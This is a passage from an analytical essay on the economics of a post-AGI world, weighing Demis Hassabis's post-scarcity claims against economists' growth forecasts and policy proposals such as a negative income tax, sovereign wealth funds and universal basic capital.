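In the survey, economists gave an average 61 percent chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid, almost the same as AI experts did. This suggests that economists understand how fast AI is improving better than Hassabis seems to think. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about growth came mainly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, not of how soon it would arrive. Most of the dispute would therefore remain even if Hassabis convinced every economist that AGI was coming in 2030.

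In written reasons summarised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the economists mostly cited bottlenecks. Power plants, chips and data centres take years to build, and firms took decades to get much out of electricity and personal computers. Some economists expected ageing populations and trade wars to offset part of the gain. Others noted that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes most of the disagreement to weak links.

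These are good reasons to expect a delay, but they don't fully justify 3.5 percent in 2050 under rapid progress. By then, robots able to do nearly all industrial work would have existed for 20 years and could have built many of the missing power plants. The economists were unsure themselves, giving an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent.

GDP would also miss some of what Hassabis has in mind, because it mainly counts what people pay for and leaves out free goods such as AlphaFold's protein structures. Conversable Economist, whose author manages the journal that published Jones's essay, suggests that decades of extra healthy life could matter more than the effect on growth. But if energy, water and materials became plentiful, people would build and consume far more, and much of that would show up in GDP. The economists' question is therefore a fair test of his prediction, though it is too early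 to expect an answer if the change begins with AGI.

### Keynes's forecast and Cowen's doubts

Jonathan Levin, the economist and Stanford president who interviewed Hassabis there, told him that social scientists rarely manage to think far beyond the world they live in. He named John Maynard Keynes, who wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* during the Depression, as an exception. Levin said the world needed another Keynes, and Hassabis suggested that one might be in the audience.

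In the essay, published in 1930, Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. He thought this would solve the "economic problem", the struggle to meet basic needs, and that people would work about 15 hours a week. That century ends in 2030, the year Hassabis expects AGI. A century of 2 percent growth gives roughly a sevenfold rise, so Keynes was right about income, but he was wrong about the working week. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen points out that even Germans work 30 to 32 hours a week. People took much of their extra leisure as longer retirement instead.

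Positional goods may partly explain why great wealth did not end the sense of scarcity in the way Keynes hoped. He separated needs that people have whatever others own from the wish to be above their neighbours, which he thought might be insatiable. A family competing for a house near a good school has a reason to keep working long hours however cheap food becomes. Since Keynes's hope was not fulfilled, there is reason to be cautious about Hassabis's version of it.

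In his talk, Cowen questioned the idea of a sharp change when AGI arrives, though he did not mention Hassabis. He accepts that AI will be very powerful, but he sees its progress as continuous and doubts that AGI is well defined. If he is right, there will be no clear point at which a post-scarcity economy begins.

Cowen expects people to spend a long time rebuilding nearly every institution, from think tanks to governments, and he is not sure they will do it well. The United States took 40 years to distribute electricity properly. He thinks AI will spread faster than that, but he rejects the idea that it could all happen in a year or two, because people are slow. He also expects some deliberate delay, with regulators still requiring drug tests on humans even when they more or less trust an AI simulation.

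## Who should receive the gains, and through what arrangements?

If AGI makes an economy much richer, the new income will go first to whoever owns the machines. In April 2025 Perrigo reminded Hassabis of his 2022 remark that abundance should reduce inequality. Perrigo objected that some people would still control the wealth while others might have no work, and suggested that sharing it would take a political revolution. Hassabis replied that he hadn't spent much time on the question, "although probably I increasingly should", and that top economists should be thinking about it a lot.

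### What Hassabis has suggested

In June 2025 Hassabis told Wired that the world would need new economic theories and asked why economists weren't working harder on them. At Davos in January 2026 he was still "constantly surprised" that so few were, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He thought there might be ways to share the new wealth more fairly, but he didn't know whether society had the right institutions. He added that sharing the wealth might, "strangely", be easier to solve than the loss of the meaning and purpose people get from their jobs.

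Hassabis may be right that a very rich economy can afford to support everyone, but sharing the gains could be politically harder than he implies. Owners have to give something up before anyone else receives a share, whereas people can look for purpose in sport or art, two of his examples, without first winning a vote.

Hassabis made his most concrete suggestions on the podcast 20VC in spring 2026, when the host, Harry Stebbings, asked about the concentration of wealth. "Maybe pension funds should be buying into all the big AI companies," he said, according to Versolexis' automatic transcript, or maybe every country should have a sovereign wealth fund to do the same. He also asked how to redistribute the gains if only a narrow part of the economy made them, and mentioned paying for infrastructure.

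Buying shares in AI companies through pension funds redistributes less than it seems to. The market price already reflects the profits investors expect, so a fund that pays it does better for its members than other investors do only if AI companies beat those expectations. The arrangement also gives nothing to people without a pension.

At Stanford in May 2026, Hassabis said it would be wrong for only a few people, companies or nations to benefit. "We really need answers now," he said in McDowell's transcript, and he promised to do his part. He also argued that a post-scarcity world must need a new economic system, probably not one that people have already tried, because those were all based on the assumption of scarcity.

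Hassabis described one arrangement, for medicine, when a student asked about Africa. He said that if Isomorphic could cut the cost of developing a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less, it could earn its money from diseases that affect rich countries and cure neglected diseases without needing a return. The free release of AlphaFold's structures is a precedent, but Hassabis praised Google's executives for agreeing to it and doubted that every company would have done the same. Patients with neglected diseases would therefore depend on the goodwill of the company's owners.

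By July 2026 Hassabis had a detailed plan for testing AI models but none for sharing the gains. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which the American securities industry regulates its brokers. AI companies would at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

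Hassabis only asked what new economic models would help everyone thrive in a post-scarcity world, and he wrote that technologists should not settle such questions alone. That is a reasonable limit for someone who is not an economist. But he did write that AI companies should pay most of the cost of testing, so he could also have said what they should pay towards everyone else's income.

### Had economists neglected the question?

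Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, took up the subject the year before Hassabis complained to TIME. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) examines an economy in which AGI reduces the role of labour. He asks what work might remain for people and which other factors of production would become more important, then sets out eight policy challenges, beginning with inequality, education, and social and political stability. He starts from much the same premise as Hassabis, though he is not replying to him.

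By late 2026, it was harder to sustain the complaint that too few people were working on the subject. Korinek (2026) discussed it in *Transformative AI* as a keynote speaker at the Bank of England in June. The following month, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) addressed taxes and public spending in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*

Much of the newer work covers the transition to an AI economy rather than what comes after. Litan (2026), in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, works out the cost of protecting workers from disruption. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies for workers into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Transition insurance helps an accountant who needs two years to find another occupation, but it helps little if AGI can do that occupation too. Hassabis still has a point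 about the period after AGI.

Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, disagrees that this period needs new theory. He argues that societies have already worked out how to deal with inequality and insecurity, and that more productive technology makes the solutions easier to carry out. His editor's introduction points out that most Americans have no job at any given time, for example because they are children, pensioners or carers. Countries already support such people with pensions, free education and health care.

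Bruenig's argument is a good answer to Hassabis's claim that no existing system will be adequate. A state that can pay a pension to a 70-year-old can pay one to a 40-year-old by the same method. His argument is weaker on funding, because today's workers pay for much of this support through taxes on their wages.

### DeepMind's economists

DeepMind had been slow to study this question. It did not advertise for a senior economist until late 2025, 15 years after its founding. The economist would lead what Storyboard18 described as a new area of research, the economics of a world with AGI, and would build simulations of how such an economy might distribute power and resources. In January 2026 the company advertised for a Chief AGI Economist in London and called the economy one of the "most critical and least understood" questions about a world with AGI, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind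 to study how economies function after AGI* (2026).

In May, Google DeepMind announced that it had hired Alex Imas as Director of AGI Economics on Legg's team, according to Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026). Imas is also a professor at the University of Chicago, as Patel noted when interviewing him.

On 16 September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI by its own staff and outside researchers. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) lists economic policy among the institute's first subjects. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) names Hassabis, Legg and Manyika as directors. The institute says its essays reflect their authors' ideas and are not Google's official view. Economic proposals in the essays are therefore not commitments by Google or Hassabis.

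### The case for a negative income tax

For the institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate 11 policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*, judging how far each would protect people's welfare and their say in a democracy, whether governments could carry it out, and whether it would hold up in different futures. A research paper of the same name by DeepMind's researchers assesses 24 measures on work, welfare and tax, in futures that range from mild disruption to an economy with no human labour. It recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

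A negative income tax pays people whose income is below a threshold, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. Suppose the state guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for every dollar earned. Someone who earns $8,000 has the payment cut by $4,000 to $8,000, for a total income of $16,000. The payment reaches zero at earnings of $24,000.

If AI then halves this person's wages to $4,000, the payment rises to $10,000 and the total falls by only $2,000, to $14,000. If the job disappears, the total falls to $12,000. Parliament doesn't have to pass a new law in either case. The scheme also helps people who keep their jobs at lower pay, which unemployment benefit usually does not. That matters if Imas is right that AI will affect wages before employment.

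Withdrawing the money at 50 percent can discourage work, because a worker keeps only half of any extra pay. At a wage of $2 an hour, the worker gains only $1 for an hour's work and may prefer to stay at home. That would be a serious drawback in today's economy but a smaller one in an economy where machines could do the work.

The researchers call their strategy "least regret". In decision theory, regret is the gap between how well a policy turns out and how well the best policy would have done in the same future. A cautious government can choose the policy whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest. The invented scores below, out of 10, show how a negative income tax could be the least-regret choice without being the best policy in any one future.

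| Policy | Score if few jobs go | Score if most jobs go | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Universal basic income | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Negative income tax | 7 | 7 | 2 |

Retraining is cheap and useful if few people lose their jobs, but nearly worthless if there are no jobs to train for. A basic income pays everyone from the start, including millions who don't need it. A negative income tax costs less while most people have good wages. If wages vanish, it pays almost everyone the full guaranteed amount, much like a basic income.

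### How far to trust the ranking

The researchers used multiple AI agents as evaluators. This lets them compare many policies across many futures, but the agents have no data from an economy without human labour, because none has existed. They must rely on what people have written about other economies. Agents built on similar models may also share the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts.

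Small errors can change the result. Suppose the agents scored a negative income tax at 7 if most jobs go, but overlooked the people who would miss out because they never file a tax return. If the score should have been 3, the policy's largest regret would rise from 2 to 6, and a basic income would rank first instead.

The criteria also involve value judgements that no evaluation can settle. A voter who cares most about preventing poverty and one who cares most about controlling AI companies could accept every score and still choose different policies.

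The case for a negative income tax is still fairly strong, because it rests mainly on how the payment adjusts to wages, which anyone can check with simple arithmetic. The agents' scores add little to that case, and evidence from real households would add more. When the US government tested negative income taxes on several thousand families between 1968 and 1982, participants worked somewhat less.

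A guarantee of $12,000 is also below the US poverty line for a single adult. It would limit hardship, but it wouldn't spread the gains as broadly as Hassabis wants. If the country's income doubled, the guarantee would stay at $12,000 until politicians raised it.

### Cash, services or capital

In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Phil Trammell and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group, compare proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces the income. They place universal basic income near the bottom because citizens receive cash and can influence the companies only through the governments they elect. A negative income tax would give citizens no more control.

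A sovereign wealth fund benefits citizens by letting the state vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Alaska's fund pays residents directly, while Norway's pays for public services. Under "universal basic capital", each citizen owns shares and can vote them without going through the state. Universal basic services, such as free housing and food, differ mainly by restricting how people can use their benefit.

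Trammell and Ho also ask why the state should hand out capital rather than cash, which people could use to buy shares. Some people might save too little because they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone from a few very rich owners, and a large fund could invest more cheaply than millions of individuals.

The size of the fund is a serious obstacle. The US has roughly 270 million adults, so paying each of them $10,000 a year would cost $2.7 trillion. At a 4 percent return after inflation, the fund would need $67.5 trillion, or $250,000 per adult. That is more than twice what the US economy produces in a year and around 30 times the size of Norway's fund, the largest in the world.

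If the government saved $600 billion a year, about 2 percent of national output, and reinvested all returns, it would need more than 40 years to build such a fund, while Hassabis expects AGI in about four years. A boom might raise returns, and at 10 percent the fund would need only $27 trillion. The government could also require AI companies to give it new shares for free. This would be much faster than buying shares, but it would amount to a tax on existing shareholders, including Alphabet's.

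The suggestion that every country should have a fund is even harder for poor countries to carry out. Kenya has about 30 million adults. To pay each of them $1,000 a year at the same 4 percent return, it would need a fund of $750 billion, more than five times its annual output. Most of that money would have to come from abroad, and Hassabis has not said who would provide it.

### Who pays when wages shrink

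Trammell and Ho choose not to address how the state would raise the money. Governments now rely heavily on taxing wages, but a fall in wages doesn't have to leave them poor if the owners' income rises by more.

In a hypothetical economy that produces 100, workers earn 60 and owners earn 40. The state taxes wages at 30 percent and owners' income at 15 percent, and collects 18 + 6 = 24. Machines then double output to 200, while wages fall to 20 and owners' income rises to 180. At the same tax rates, the state's revenue rises to 6 + 27 = 33, but workers' income after tax falls from 42 to 14.

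The state needs 52 to make up that loss of 28 and keep its existing services. Taxes on wages raise 6, so owners must pay 46, about 26 percent of their income. They would keep 134, compared with 34 before the machines arrived. If output rose only to 120, with wages again at 20, the same plan would take 46 percent of the owners' income. The burden of redistribution therefore depends partly on whether Hassabis or the more sceptical economists are right about growth.

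The state could tax spending instead, so that owners paid when they bought something. But if they put most of their profits into more machines, there would be little spending to tax, and the state would have to tax profits or the machines. Companies can shift profits to countries with lower taxes, which is one reason to prefer a fund that owns shares. It is also a reason for governments to agree on a minimum tax, though the governments of countries with the biggest AI companies would have the most to lose from sharing the revenue.

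### What happens when people can't strike

Perrigo objected to any such scheme. He argued that people in the West won democracy largely because they could withhold their labour and threaten to overthrow the state, and that AGI could take away both powers. A government might introduce a basic income while it still needed workers and cut it once it no longer needed them.

Hassabis told Perrigo that society might have to evolve into something better than democracy, which he called "not a panacea", though he didn't know what. He had said earlier in the interview that a world without scarcity would probably need a new political philosophy, and he now added that people would need "a new philosophy of how to live".

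A new philosophy might persuade people that everyone deserves a share of the wealth. Perrigo's objection concerns owners who remain unpersuaded, and Hassabis didn't answer it. The possibility of replacing democracy makes the problem worse, because voting would be the main power left to people without work or capital.

Trammell and Ho explain the history behind this worry. Industrial employers needed skilled workers, and the cities and schools that supplied them also made it easier for workers to organise. If machines do all the work, rulers lose that reason to keep the population educated and content. As an extreme remedy, they describe giving each citizen legal ownership of some machines and a switch to turn them off, so that people could stop production as strikers do now. They acknowledge that switches able to destroy vital equipment would be extremely dangerous.

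They also think the worry may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, especially the old. This is evidence that support can outlast a person's usefulness to employers, but it comes from societies where most voters work or have worked, and expect to be old themselves. Owners of machines would have no similar reason to expect to need a basic income one day.

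The objection is a good reason to settle who owns the capital before AGI arrives, while employers and governments still need people's work, though it doesn't show that redistribution would collapse.
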